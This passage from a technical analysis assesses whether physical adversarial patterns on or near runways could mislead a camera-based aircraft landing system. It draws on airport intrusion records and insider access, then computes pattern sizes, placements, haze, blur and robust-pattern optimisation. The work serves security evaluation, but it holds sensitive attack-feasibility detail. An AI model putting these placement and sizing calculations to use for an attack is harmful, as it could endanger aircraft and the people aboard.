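There are few more recent figures. The FAA recorded 70 "vehicle/pedestrian deviations" in the first quarter of 2026, Sottile reports. That category covers people and vehicles that enter a runway or taxiway without permission, including airport staff who misunderstand an instruction. William Rankin, who researches airport management, told Sottile that pedestrian incursions average between zero and five a year. Jeff Price, a former assistant security director at Denver's airport, estimated that there are perhaps dozens of perimeter breaches a year, according to KUNC's *Denver airport security initially missed trespasser who was killed by plane* (2026). His estimate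 is close to the old press count.

Jacobson thinks breaches have probably fallen since 2015, because the media have reported few. This is weak evidence, since Pritchard and Mendoza found that TSA and several airports had started withholding details. Jacobson says more credibly that nobody has collected comprehensive figures since 2015, apart from the update that ran into early 2016.

These numbers don't give the probability of a successful attack. Many of the intruders were drunk, disoriented or delusional, and airport officials said no case involved a known terrorist plot. A prepared attacker would presumably be better at getting in, but would also have to carry more and stay longer. The counts also leave out intruders nobody noticed, though a large pattern left on a runway would be hard to miss afterwards.

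### How long intruders had

In the most serious recent case, an airliner taking off from Denver on 8 May 2026 struck and killed a man on the runway. He had entered the airport two minutes earlier, according to PBS's *Pedestrian killed after being struck by Frontier Airlines plane taking off* (2026). A sensor had raised an alarm, but staff misread its cause. They learned that someone was on the runway only when the pilot reported the impact (Brown, 2026).

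The Denver incident shows that a person can get onto a runway at a large, fenced and monitored airport. It is much weaker evidence that someone could lay a pattern there, because the man was inside, unnoticed, for only about two minutes before an aircraft arrived.

Experts disagree about how to respond. Steven Wallace, a former head of accident investigations at the FAA, told Brown that the incident was a one-off and would not justify costly improvements nationwide. Jim Hall, a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, feared copycats and wanted more staff and surveillance at Denver. Vasile (2026) reports in *Passengers, Crew Sue Denver Airport After Fatal Runway Strike* that passengers and crew have since sued the airport, alleging that it could have done more.

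Other intruders may have had more time on the airfield. A stranded jet skier once crossed at least one runway at New York's JFK, seemingly undetected, according to Sottile. Another man reached parked aircraft there in December 2015, and the authorities never found him. These are the best civilian examples to support the view that an attacker could work undisturbed, although neither man is known to have left anything on the runway.

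Several other intruders in 2026 drew attention to themselves. *Man arrested after driving motorhome onto active runway at B.C. airport* (Steacy, 2026) describes one at Abbotsford, Canada, in July. In August, a 17-year-old driver hit a parked aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *Driver Breaches Airport Fence, Hits Parked Aircraft*). Police also arrested a passenger who allegedly drove a stolen airport vehicle across the apron at John Wayne Airport in California (McGreal, 2026, *Intruder breaches airport security, takes stolen tarmac vehicle on reckless rampage*).

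Climate protesters have reached the tarmac at European airports, but their protests don't show that an attacker could spend hours there undetected. Members of the German group Letzte Generation stopped flights at Berlin for over an hour in November 2022 and at Hamburg for several hours in July 2023. A protest at Frankfurt in July 2024 led to about 140 cancelled flights. The protesters wanted to be seen, and the disruption lasted as long as it did because police had to remove people who had glued themselves down. While a runway is closed, there are also no aircraft landing on it for an attacker to mislead.

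Two protests involving paint come closer to this kind of attack. In June 2024 members of Just Stop Oil sprayed two private jets at London Stansted, and police arrested them. A year later, members of Palestine Action sprayed paint on two military aircraft at Brize Norton, a Royal Air Force base, and left before anybody stopped them. The group said it had also sprayed paint across the runway. If so, people have painted part of a guarded runway and escaped, which counts against the engineers' argument. However, the attack would be harder than splashing red paint, because the attacker would have to reproduce the colours and proportions of a computed pattern over an area large enough for a distant camera to see, and the pattern would have to go unreported until an aircraft arrived.

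Outsiders can get in, contrary to what the engineers say. The evidence better supports a narrower version of their argument, that an outsider is unlikely to have enough time unnoticed on a busy airline runway to lay something large and have it stay there. There is little comparable evidence for quiet airfields. No national count of intrusions exists for them, and much of the argument depends on how often someone checks the runway.

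### Badge holders and contractors

Fences do little to stop people whose jobs take them inside. GAO reports that TSA and the FBI describe the insider threat as one of aviation security's most pressing concerns. GAO's examples include a baggage handler at Atlanta's airport who allegedly used his credentials in 2014 to repeatedly bring guns into the passenger area.

Vetting of airport workers also has gaps. In a November 2026 report, the homeland security inspector general found that TSA had failed to enforce its own screening rules at about 20 airports, according to Newhouse (2026), in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*. Some workers kept active badges for months despite disqualifying notices. One had a badge for 177 days, and some airports failed to comply for as long as 1,082 days, according to Bureaucracy Times' *TSA Let Uncleared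 Airport Workers Access Secure Areas, Watchdog Finds* (2026). The worker with the 177-day badge had unverified eligibility to work in the United States, and the auditors did not establish that this worker was dangerous. The finding makes background checks look less dependable, but does not show that hostile people have reached runways.

A contractor who repaints markings is a more relevant insider than a baggage handler. Tyres and weather wear the paint away, so airports have to close the runway to repaint it. The crew has hours on the surface, the right equipment and a legitimate reason to be painting. One airport told GAO that physically screening workers would cost about $35 million in the first year, but screeners look for prohibited items and would have no reason to stop the crew from bringing in paint.

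However, the crew works from a drawing, and the airport checks the result. Part 139 lists construction among the conditions that can require an extra inspection, and the inspectors are trained in markings. They would easily notice a large, unfamiliar pattern, and there would be few suspects. There appears to be no published case of a worker altering runway markings to mislead an aircraft. An insider is still the most plausible person to get a large pattern onto the runway of a major airport, but the inspection would have to fail or someone else would have to cooperate. Researchers who describe an attack that relies on an insider should state this, because the attack depends on the airport's controls on its own staff as much as on the neural network.

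### Land outside the fence

The land under the approach is the easiest to reach. It may belong to a farmer, a business or a town, and its owner can be there at any hour. Public roads may cross it, and nobody has to inspect it every day. Aviation rules for this land mostly restrict tall structures and lights that could confuse pilots, so a flat pattern on a field or roof may not break any of them.

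A pattern on the land under the approach could also last a long time. In 1978 the photographer Mark Gubin painted "Welcome to Cleveland" in letters about six feet high on a roof under the flight path to Milwaukee's airport, as a joke on arriving passengers. Pilots and passengers could see it, but it stayed for decades because nobody had a reason to remove it.

In Daedalean's landing system, the detector's image covers a lot of this land, but the extractor receives only the enlarged box around the runway. A rough calculation of the extractor's view assumes flat ground, an aircraft on the centreline, a runway 1,500 metres long and 30 metres wide, and a box enlarged three times in each direction around its centre.

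A point on flat ground at distance *x* appears below the horizon by an amount proportional to 1/*x*. If the threshold is at distance *d* and the runway has length *L*, the height of the original box is proportional to 1/*d* − 1/(*d* + *L*). The enlarged box extends one more box height below the threshold, so the nearest ground it contains is at distance 1/(2/*d* − 1/(*d* + *L*)).

| Aircraft's distance to the threshold | Ground visible to the extractor before the threshold |
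|---|---|
| 3,700 m | about 830 m |
| 2,000 m | 600 m |
| 1,000 m | 375 m |
| 560 m | about 240 m |

When the aircraft is 2 kilometres out, the view is only 90 metres wide at the threshold and about 63 metres wide at its nearest edge. Most land under the wider approach area never enters the view, and land that enters early drops out as the aircraft gets closer.

Some of the remaining land belongs to the airport. FAA design standards call for a cleared safety area that extends 1,000 feet (305 metres) beyond the runway's end at airports designed for most airliners, but only 240 feet (73 metres) at fields for the smallest aircraft. If the fence stood at the end of that area and the aircraft were 2 kilometres out, land outside the fence would fill about 19 per cent of the extractor's image at the airline airport and 30 per cent at the small field. Fences are often further away, and the FAA encourages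 airports to own or control more of the land beyond the runway. The comparison still suggests that the small field is more exposed both inside and outside its fence.

Land that fills part of the image does not necessarily influence the pose estimate. The extractor must find the sides of a runway, and the scenery before the threshold differs from airport to airport, so training on many airports should teach it to rely mostly on the runway itself. It may still respond to other parts of the image. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019), Lee and Kolter used a patch to make a common detector miss objects elsewhere in the image that the patch did not touch. Because that network detected everyday objects, their result does not show that a pattern in a field could shift a runway pose estimate.

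No published study appears to have measured how much a runway network's pose estimate depends on the land outside the airport fence. A developer could measure this without printing anything, by replacing that land with different scenery in many test images and recording how far the estimate shifts. Small shifts would suggest that ordinary scenery has little effect, although a pattern computed to mislead the network could still have a larger one. Large shifts would be a problem even without an attacker, because farmers plough fields and towns put up buildings.

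## How large a patch looks from an approaching aircraft

When an aircraft on a normal approach is one nautical mile from a ten-metre-square sheet laid at the runway threshold, the sheet is about 13 pixels wide and less than one pixel tall in the image from the camera on Daedalean's prototype. The height supports the engineers who say that a patch would be too small to matter, but the width leaves room for the reply that an attacker would choose a different shape.

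### From metres on the ground to pixels

An object of width *W* at distance *R* produces an image *fW/R* wide, where *f* is the lens's focal length, roughly the distance from the lens to the sensor. If *f* is in pixels, the image width is too.

A patch lying flat on the ground also has a length *L* along the direction of flight, and the camera sees that length nearly edge-on. When the line of sight meets the ground at an angle θ, the patch covers about

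*fW/R* pixels across by *fL*·sin θ/*R* pixels up and down.

The factor sin θ is the foreshortening. At 3 degrees it is 0.052, so the patch looks only about 5 per cent as long as it is. Road authorities paint letters long and thin because drivers also see them at a shallow angle.

The prototype's camera has 4,096 by 3,000 pixels, each 3.45 micrometres across, according to FLIR's *Specifications and Frame Rates*. Its lens has a focal length of 8 millimetres, according to Aegis Electronic Group's *VS Technology VS-0828HV 12MP 1.1" Fixed Focal Length Lens (Discontinued)*. Dividing the focal length by the pixel width gives an *f* of about 2,320 pixels. With this lens, the camera should see about 83 degrees from side to side, close to the 85.7 degrees that Aegis Electronic Group lists. Using the listed angle instead gives an *f* about 5 per cent lower, so the pixel counts below could be slightly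 too high.

| Distance to the patch | Size of a flat 10 m square in the camera image |
|---|---|
| 2 nautical miles (3,704 m) | 6 × 0.3 pixels |
| 1 nautical mile (1,852 m) | 13 × 0.7 pixels |
| 0.3 nautical miles (556 m) | 42 × 2.2 pixels |

The sheet becomes two pixels tall only when the aircraft is about 607 metres away. That is 50 metres before the prototype reaches the inner edge of its operational volume, or less than a second and a half of flight at 70 knots.

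The sheet looks larger to the camera if the approach is steeper or if the attacker lays the sheet before the threshold. Balduzzi and colleagues designed the system for slopes of up to 8 degrees. At that angle the sheet appears 2.7 times as tall, though still under two pixels at one nautical mile. A sheet laid before the threshold is nearer to the aircraft, and the camera looks down on it more steeply. If it lies 200 metres short of the threshold, it covers about 65 by 5 pixels when the aircraft reaches the inner edge.

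A patch less than one pixel tall still shows up in the image, because each pixel records the average light from the ground it covers. The sheet appears as a faint streak 13 pixels wide. The streak can preserve changes in shade from left to right, but not along the runway. The colour version of the camera, which the prototype used, captures colour less accurately than brightness, because each pixel measures only red, green or blue and software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. A streak one row high can therefore come out in the wrong colour. All these figures assume a sharp image, without haze or motion blur.

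### What is left after the crop

The runway detector works on the full image, so the figures above apply to it directly. The extractor receives only the crop, resized to 128 by 128 pixels.

The runway is the same as before, 1,500 metres long and 30 metres wide, and the aircraft is on the centreline. At one nautical mile, the runway's box is about 38 by 54 camera pixels. The software crops an area three times as large in each direction, 113 by 163 pixels, and resizes it to 128 by 128. Balduzzi and colleagues don't say whether the crop keeps its proportions, so the table assumes that the software resizes each side separately.

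| Distance to the threshold | Crop before resizing | 10 m square at the threshold, after resizing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nautical miles | 56 × 105 pixels | 14 × 0.4 pixels |
| 1 nautical mile | 113 × 163 pixels | 14 × 0.5 pixels |
| 0.3 nautical miles | 376 × 266 pixels | 14 × 1.1 pixels |

The width stays at 14 pixels because the crop always shows 90 metres of ground at the threshold, and the sheet takes up a ninth of that. At two nautical miles this width is misleading, because the software has stretched six pixels of information over 14. If the crop keeps its proportions instead, the sheet is about 8 pixels wide at two nautical miles and 10 at one.

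The last column does not depend on the focal length or the glide slope angle. Both enlarge the patch and the runway by the same factor, and the software then scales the runway's box to a fixed size. The patch's size in the extractor's input depends on how large the patch is compared with the runway, and how far away both are.

### How long a marking would have to be

The first formula slightly overstates the height of a long marking, because the far end is further away than the near end. A more exact version measures from the horizon. On flat ground, a point seen at an angle θ below the horizontal appears *f*·tan θ pixels below the horizon. For this camera at 3 degrees, that is about 122 pixels. The whole runway and all the land beyond it fit into those 122 rows, whatever the distance.

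To cover *n* of them, a marking whose near end is at distance *R* must have a length of

*L* = *nR* / (*f*·tan θ − *n*).

| Height in the camera image | Length needed at 2 nautical miles | At 1 nautical mile | At 0.3 nautical miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 31 m | 15 m | 5 m |
| 5 pixels | 159 m | 79 m | 24 m |
| 10 pixels | 332 m | 166 m | 50 m |
| 20 pixels | 729 m | 365 m | 109 m |

At one nautical mile, a patch must be 8 metres wide to span ten pixels across the image, but 166 metres long to span ten pixels of height. A pattern that looks square to the camera at that distance is therefore about twenty times as long as it is wide.

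The runway's markings give a sense of scale. Under FAA standards, the stripes at the threshold are 150 feet (46 metres) long and the painted runway number is 60 feet (18 metres) high. At one nautical mile, the stripes are about 3 pixels tall and the number is barely more than one, so a change to the number would be hardly visible to the camera until late in the approach.

### Which parts of the image move the output

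A visible patch may have little effect if the network's output doesn't depend on that part of the image. Balduzzi and colleagues tested which parts matter by sliding an 8 by 8 pixel square across the extractor's 128 by 128 pixel input, blurring whatever lay under it, and mapping how far the computed pose moved. They did this for approaches to three runways, at Brno in the Czech Republic, Buochs in Switzerland and Valkaria in Florida.

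The estimated pose changed most when the square covered the runway, especially its corners and lines, or the horizon. Other areas mattered little. At Buochs, however, the corners mattered less and the surroundings more as the aircraft got closer, particularly for glide slope, distance and height. This weakens the case for dismissing patches on the land before the threshold, because they look largest at that stage.

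An 8-pixel square covers a large area of ground. At one nautical mile from the 1,500-metre runway, a square centred on the threshold covers a strip about 155 metres long and 5.6 metres wide, or 8 metres wide if the crop keeps its proportions. A square centred on the runway's far end covers about 10 by 510 metres. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about a sheet the size of a tennis court, which would fill only a small part of one square.

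In a second test, the team blurred either the whole runway or everything except the runway, and tracked the errors through each approach. Blurring the runway nearly always increased the errors much more. The team also marked several stretches for further study, the longest lasting 20 seconds.

An attacker painting on the ground can't alter the horizon. On flat land, the horizon enters the crop only when the aircraft's distance to the threshold is less than the runway's length. The attacker can alter the corners and lines, but only by painting on the runway itself, which is the hardest ground to get to at a large airport.

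The experiment is a poor measure of safety. Blurring removes information, while an attacker's pattern adds false information, and a computed pattern could do more damage in the same area. The team chose blur over black squares partly because a black square looks unlike anything in training and might cause errors for that reason alone. A patch might cause errors for the same reason. The network had also trained on other approaches to all three airfields. On runways it had never seen, its median error in locating the threshold was 17 pixels at one point in training, against 1 to 6 pixels on these three. It may rely on different parts of the image when the runway is unfamiliar.

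Distance also affects how much harm an error does. According to the same team's sensitivity analysis, the computed distance, height and glide slope barely change with small errors in the network's six numbers when the aircraft is aligned with the runway and less than a kilometre away. Far out, the sides of the runway look almost parallel, and a small error in the angle between them can change the computed pose a lot. So as the aircraft approaches, a flat patch takes up more of the image, but an error of a given size does less harm. This is a better argument for the engineers than pixel counts alone, although it wouldn't hold against a pattern that caused large errors close in.

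### The river that looked like a runway

The other evidence is that the prototype briefly tracked a river with two bridges during cruise. This supports the researchers' argument because the tracking software did not filter out the error.

That software offers a runway for selection only after a series of confident detections, which removes errors that flicker from frame to frame. Balduzzi and colleagues treat a real object that resembles a runway, such as a stretch of road or a river, as a separate problem, because the object stays in place and the network can make the same mistake every time. A pattern on the ground would pose this second kind of problem.

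The size a false runway would need helps the engineers. On the first test approach, the prototype locked on to a runway 975 metres long and 23 metres wide from about 1.9 nautical miles, on a 4-degree slope, when the runway covered roughly 15 by 35 camera pixels. To fill the same area from one nautical mile on a 3-degree slope, a false runway would have to be about 12 metres wide and 750 metres long. At 0.3 nautical miles it could be under 4 metres wide and 225 metres long, but by then the system would normally have been following the real runway for over a minute. The detector might well accept something that covers fewer pixels, since the system was only meant to work from two nautical miles inwards and may not have been at its limit. Still, a false runway has to be on the scale of a real one, as the river was. The camera also looks down on nearby ground more steeply from cruising height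 than on approach, so the river probably looked less foreshortened than a pattern at an airfield would.

The monitor for unfamiliar images was off during that flight, but the team later tested it on false detections collected in the air. At the setting they chose, it accepted 96.4 per cent of real runway images, and 98.6 per cent of the images it accepted contained a runway. It would probably have rejected most scenes like the river. However, these false detections were accidental, and a pattern computed to get past the monitor would be a harder test.

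### Patches in published attacks, scaled up to a runway

Published patches are usually small compared with the object they hide, and researchers sometimes cite this to show that an attack needs little material. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) placed patches of two sizes on parked aircraft in satellite and Google Earth images. The sides of the patches were 20 per cent and 10 per cent as long as those of the aircraft's bounding box. They compared each patch with one of random noise of the same size, to separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering part of the image.

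The smaller patch cut average precision to 37.8 per cent, compared with 94.0 per cent for noise of the same size. The larger one cut it to 5.6 per cent, but noise of that size alone cut it to 52.3 per cent. Adhikari and colleagues did not print a patch, but their results show that one with 1 per cent of the box's area can greatly reduce average precision, at least when an attacker has full access to the network and inserts the patch digitally.

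In *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, also a digital test, Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas scaled their patches to 30 per cent of the object's box in drone images. For one detector, the average precision across cars, trucks, buses and people fell from 0.66 to 0.11. A random patch lowered it to 0.40, so nearly half of the drop came from covering the object. For trucks, random patches alone cut average precision from 0.46 to 0.14.

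The table applies these ratios to the 1,500-metre runway, with the near end of the patch at the threshold and the aircraft one nautical mile away. It assumes the 30 per cent refers to each side of the box.

| Patch side as a share of the object's box | Size in the camera image | Size on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 4 × 5 pixels | 3 × 87 m |
| 20 per cent | 8 × 11 pixels | 6 × 182 m |
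| 30 per cent | 11 × 16 pixels | 9 × 287 m |

"Ten per cent of the object" thus means a strip as long as a football pitch. That is about 260 square metres of material, which is not an absurd amount, and a shorter runway would need less. But a patch of 4 by 5 pixels has only about 20 values, so it can hardly carry a detailed pattern. A study that reports patch size only as a share of the object omits how many pixels the patch covered, which a reader should ask about.

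The 20 per cent patch is almost the same size in the extractor's crop as the square that Balduzzi and colleagues blurred. Their experiment was therefore at the right scale for this comparison, but it used blur rather than an attacker's pattern, and it tested a network that measures geometry rather than one that detects objects.

Adhikari and colleagues also tried a 20 per cent patch placed next to the aircraft. It lowered average precision only to 83.3 per cent, against 99.0 per cent with noise. A less colourful version of the small patch was also much weaker than the original. These results suggest that an attack would be less effective if the attacker couldn't reach the runway or if the patch's colours blurred together at a distance.

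### Strips, altered markings and upright objects

Foreshortening shrinks a patch only along the runway, so the claim that "patches vanish" is too broad. A stripe running along the runway keeps its full width and can be long enough to stay visible. At one nautical mile, a stripe one metre wide and as long as the 1,500-metre runway would be just over a pixel wide at its near end and 54 pixels tall. The camera would detect it, and the blurring experiment suggests that lines on the runway are among the features the network relies on most.

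The geometry therefore supports the researchers' claim about stripes. The harder part is painting 1,500 square metres of a surface that crews and inspectors look at every day. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether such a stripe would shift the computed pose, or by how much. A bar across the runway would be harder for the camera to pick up, because it must extend about 15 metres along the runway to appear one pixel high from one nautical mile away.

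Altering existing markings would take less paint, and a changed marking might attract less attention than a strange pattern. But markings near the threshold, such as the stripes and the runway number, are only a few pixels tall for most of the approach, so small changes to them would take effect late. By then the computed height and distance are less sensitive to errors.

Upright surfaces are barely foreshortened. A board facing the aircraft looks about 19 times as tall as the same board lying flat and seen at 3 degrees. At one nautical mile, the upright board needs to be only 80 centimetres high to cover one pixel, while a flat sheet needs to be 15 metres long. A roof pitched at 30 degrees towards the aircraft keeps more than half of its apparent length. The "Welcome to Cleveland" letters in Milwaukee, which lie flat, would be one pixel tall to a camera viewing them at 3 degrees only from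 about 220 metres away, although passengers looking down from a window could see them.

Finding a place for the upright object is harder. At the threshold, the extractor's crop reaches only 30 metres beyond each side of the runway. Airports keep that ground clear of solid objects because aircraft sometimes run off the side, so a large board there would be a hazard to any aircraft. Beyond the far end of the runway, the crop covers much more land, including buildings outside the airport fence. At one nautical mile, a wall 10 metres high and 500 metres past the end of the runway would be about 6 camera pixels tall. The blurring results suggest that such scenery has little effect on the network's output, but they come from only three airfields, and none of the buildings had a computed pattern on it.

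### What a sharper camera changes

A longer lens makes the patch cover more pixels. VST's catalogue lists lenses of 25, 35 and 50 mm for the same sensor size. With the 50 mm lens, *f* rises to about 14,500 pixels, and the ten-metre square covers 78 by 4 pixels at one nautical mile. Smaller pixels have the same effect. 1stVision's *GigE Area scan camera Teledyne DALSA BFS-PGE-120S6 FLIR Blackfly S GigE BFS-PGE-120S6* describes a related camera with the same number of pixels, each 2.74 micrometres across, which raises *f* to about 2,920 with an 8 mm lens. The square would then cover 16 by 0.8 pixels at the same distance. With either change, the flat square still looks 19 times as wide as it is tall.

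Both options narrow the view. The 50 mm lens covers only 8 degrees to either side, while the prototype has to find runways when the camera points up to 30 degrees away from them. An aircraft flying at 70 knots in a 15-knot crosswind turns its nose about 12 degrees into the wind, which would put the runway outside the view of a fixed 50 mm camera. A designer could avoid this by adding cameras, which Balduzzi and colleagues mention as an option, or by using a sensor with many more pixels.

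Future systems may therefore capture patches in more detail than the 2021 prototype, and arguments based on its 8 mm lens will become outdated. The effect differs between the two networks. The detector receives the full image, so a sharper camera exposes it to smaller patterns, unless the designer shrinks the image first to save computing time. Shrinking it to a quarter of its width would divide every camera-pixel figure given here by four.

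A better camera changes little for the extractor while its input stays at 128 by 128 pixels, because the software discards the added detail. At one nautical mile, the square at the threshold is still 14 pixels wide and half a pixel tall. Enlarging the input to 512 by 512 pixels would let the system measure the runway more accurately, but it would also give an attacker more pixels to work with, since the square would grow to 57 by 2 pixels.

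Some newer designs work at shorter distances than these. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) analyses a hypothetical system that uses cameras on the nose and both wings to keep an aircraft on the centreline after touchdown. The cameras view markings from metres away rather than kilometres, so a patch too small to matter on approach could fill a large part of their view.

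## Changing viewpoint, light and motion blur

A camera records a printed pattern differently in every frame as viewpoint, light and motion blur change. Engineers who doubt physical attacks argue that these changes destroy the pattern's effect, and early experiments supported them. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) recounts that small transformations could make misleading images harmless, and that some researchers concluded physical attacks were no threat. Other researchers responded by computing patterns designed to work across many views. Whether such a pattern could work on a runway depends on how much the view changes during an approach.

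### What changes on the way down

Distance changes the most. Between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles, a patch becomes about seven times as wide and as tall in the camera image. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* that neighbouring colours mix when seen from further away, so fine detail disappears and only large blocks of colour remain.

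The patch grows less in the runway extractor's input than in the detector's, because the extractor's crop keeps a ten-metre patch at the threshold about 14 pixels wide throughout the approach. Within that crop, the patch mainly gets sharper. This helps an attacker, who can compute a pattern for one width instead of a sevenfold range of widths.

The viewing angle hardly changes during the approach. Balduzzi and colleagues measure the glide slope angle from a point 46 metres past the threshold. If an aircraft descends towards that point at 3 degrees, its camera sees a patch at the threshold at an angle of 3.04 degrees from 2 nautical miles away and 3.25 degrees from 0.3 nautical miles. An attacker can stretch the pattern to suit that angle, but an aircraft on a steeper glide slope would see it with the wrong proportions.

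Even at these small angles, the aircraft's sideways position can change the pattern's shape considerably. In the image, a line painted along the runway leans from vertical by arctan(*y*/*h*), where *y* is the aircraft's sideways distance from the line and *h* is its height. For an aircraft 20 metres to one side, the line leans by 11 degrees at a height of 100 metres, about one nautical mile out, and by 34 degrees at 30 metres. Lines across the runway stay level, so the pattern is skewed. An attacker must either allow for this or rely on the aircraft staying close to the centreline.

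### Ink, sunlight and haze

Printing changes a pattern's colours. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, found significant colour errors in the best commercial 3D printing of the time. A printed pattern's brightness also depends on the light falling on it, whereas a pattern pasted into an image keeps its own brightness. *Digital-to-Physical Visual Consistency Optimization for Adversarial Patch Generation in Remote Sensing Scenes* (2024) presents a method that matches the pattern to the background's lighting while computing the pattern. The tests used simulated 3D scenes, not printed patches.

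Reflected skylight is a further problem at shallow viewing angles, and tests at close range would not reveal it. According to the Fresnel equations, which describe reflection from smooth surfaces, a glossy plastic sheet seen at 3 degrees reflects about 74 per cent of the skylight that reaches it from the far side. It lets out only about a quarter of the light coming back from the print underneath, so the camera would record mostly reflected sky. A matt surface reduces this effect, but rain would make it glossy again.

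Haze weakens the pattern more as the camera gets further away. In the usual formula, the difference in brightness between two colours at distance *R* is *e*^(−3.9*R*/*V*) times its original value, where *V* is the visibility.

| Distance | Contrast left, visibility 4 km | Visibility 10 km | Visibility 20 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nautical miles | 3% | 23% | 48% |
| 1 nautical mile | 16% | 48% | 70% |
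| 0.3 nautical miles | 58% | 80% | 90% |

When visibility is 4 kilometres, the lowest the prototype was designed for, a pattern has almost no contrast for the first half of the approach. The runway markings have almost none either, so the landing system would work poorly too. Sensor noise, the random error in each pixel, has the greatest effect in these conditions because it easily hides the little contrast that remains.

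On a clear day, haze does little to disrupt an attack. Glare may disrupt it more, but again may also interfere with the vision system itself. On the first few approaches of the second Florida flight, the low sun was in the camera's view and caused severe glare across the image.

### Expectation over transformation

Athalye and colleagues introduced the standard way of making a pattern survive such changes, called expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker chooses a set *T* of changes the pattern should withstand, such as rotations, enlargements and changes in brightness. The software then searches for the pattern *p* that maximises

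E[log P(*y* | *t*(*p*))] − λ·E[*d*(*t*(*p*), *t*(*x*))].

Here *t* is a random change from *T*, and E is the average over such changes. P(*y* | *t*(*p*)) is the probability the network assigns to the wrong answer *y* when its input is the changed pattern. The second term limits how different the pattern looks from the original object *x*, where *d* measures the difference and λ sets the term's weight.

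The software draws a batch of random changes, applies each one to the pattern, and calculates how to adjust the colours to improve the average result across the batch. It then draws new changes and repeats. For three-dimensional objects, Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 views, at least eight of them new each time.

Athalye and colleagues report that a pattern generally needs a larger alteration to withstand a wider range of changes, such as rotation, shifting and resizing rather than rotation alone. When they altered flat images, the network gave the attacker's chosen answer in 96.4 per cent of random views. For simulated 3D objects, which the camera could see from any side, the rate was 83.4 per cent even though the average alteration was about 100 times as large. The two tasks differ in other ways, so the wider set of views does not account for all of the increase in alteration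 size.

A visible patch on a runway doesn't have to resemble anything, so an attacker could drop the second term. But a pattern that has to work from more views will work less well in each one unless the attacker makes it larger. If the range of views is too wide, no pattern works.

Athalye and colleagues also tested the method on printed objects. They photographed a 3D-printed turtle 100 times from different viewpoints, and the network classified it as a rifle in 82 of the photos and as a turtle in only two. It classified a printed baseball as an espresso in 59 of 100 photos. A change of viewpoint therefore does not always defeat physical attacks. But the farthest simulated camera was only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest, while the distance changes by a factor of 6.7 during an approach. The method does not guarantee that an attack will work outside the set of conditions chosen for the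 simulation.

Later researchers have mostly varied the same few things. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) attacked software that detects people, using rotations of up to 20 degrees and random changes in size, noise, brightness and contrast. It mentions blur and viewing angle among the difficulties of filming a printed patch, but doesn't list either among its simulated changes. Shrestha and colleagues accounted for a drone camera's perspective and distance. Wei, Pu and colleagues write in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (2025) that many attacks combine several changes, and that it is often unclear how much each contributes.

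Adding more changes can even hinder the search for an effective pattern, as Woo found with simulated weather. This would be expected if each extra condition uses up some of the pattern's limited capacity.

An attacker who knows the approach path can design the pattern for a narrower set of conditions. For example, if the pattern only has to work from 0.6 to 0.3 nautical miles, its apparent size changes twofold instead of sevenfold. The pattern could be stronger over that range, but it would have less time to affect the aircraft.

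### How far the image smears

Motion blur happens when the image moves across the sensor while the camera is collecting light. On an approach, an aircraft's speed barely blurs a pattern on the ground, because the view expands from the point the aircraft is flying towards and objects near that point hardly move in the image.

An object at distance *R* and angle α from the direction of flight moves about *fvτ*·sin α/*R* pixels during an exposure of length τ, where *v* is the aircraft's speed. At 70 knots the aircraft travels 18 centimetres in 5 milliseconds, the longest exposure the prototype allowed. From 0.3 nautical miles, a patch at the threshold is about a quarter of a degree from the direction of flight, so it moves 0.003 pixels. A patch 200 metres short of the threshold moves about 0.04 pixels.

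Rotation matters far more. If the camera turns at a rate ω, in radians per second, the image near its centre moves *f*ωτ pixels. At 5 degrees per second, or 0.087 radians per second, this gives

2,320 × 0.087 × 0.005 ≈ 1 pixel.

The effect of a one-pixel smear depends on its direction. A ten-metre-square patch at the threshold is 13 pixels wide and 0.7 pixels tall from one nautical mile away, and 42 pixels wide and 2.2 pixels tall from 0.3 nautical miles. A one-pixel smear caused by the nose swinging left or right barely affects a patch that wide, but one caused by the nose pitching up or down is longer than the patch's height at one nautical mile and almost half its height at 0.3.

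Motion blur seriously weakens fine patterns but has little effect on coarse ones. If a pattern repeats every *P* pixels, a smear of *b* pixels multiplies its contrast by sin(π*b*/*P*)/(π*b*/*P*). A one-pixel smear therefore removes 36 per cent of the contrast from detail that repeats every two pixels, the finest the camera can record. It removes 10 per cent when the detail repeats every four pixels and less than 2 per cent when it repeats every ten.

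In rougher air, a gust that pitches the nose at 10 degrees per second would double the smear to two pixels. Rolling causes less smear if the runway is near the centre of the image, because the image rotates about that point. If the runway is 500 pixels from the centre, a roll of 20 degrees per second smears it by about 0.9 pixels.

Vibration could matter more than turning. An engine running at 2,400 revolutions per minute rotates 40 times a second. If it rocked the camera by 0.05 degrees either way at that rate, a 5-millisecond exposure would smear the image by 0.4 to 2.4 pixels, depending on when the exposure began, so even a badly vibrating camera would take some fairly sharp pictures. The 0.05-degree figure is only illustrative, and a good mount would reduce the vibration.

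Shorter exposures reduce all of these figures in proportion. By photographers' usual rule of thumb, a camera at f/2.8 and a sensitivity of ISO 100 needs an exposure of about 0.3 milliseconds in full sun and 2.5 under heavy cloud. A turn of 5 degrees per second would then smear the image by 0.06 pixels in sun or 0.5 under cloud. The prototype had a fixed aperture, so as the light faded it could only expose for longer, up to the limit, after which its pictures got darker. Blur is therefore mainly a problem for attackers in dim light, and the prototype already had difficulty finding runways at dusk.

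A longer lens enlarges the smear and the patch equally, so it doesn't change the comparison. The extractor's crop affects it because, at 0.3 nautical miles, the software shrinks the crop's height by about half. A one-pixel vertical smear therefore covers only about half a pixel in the network's input.

### Patches designed for distance

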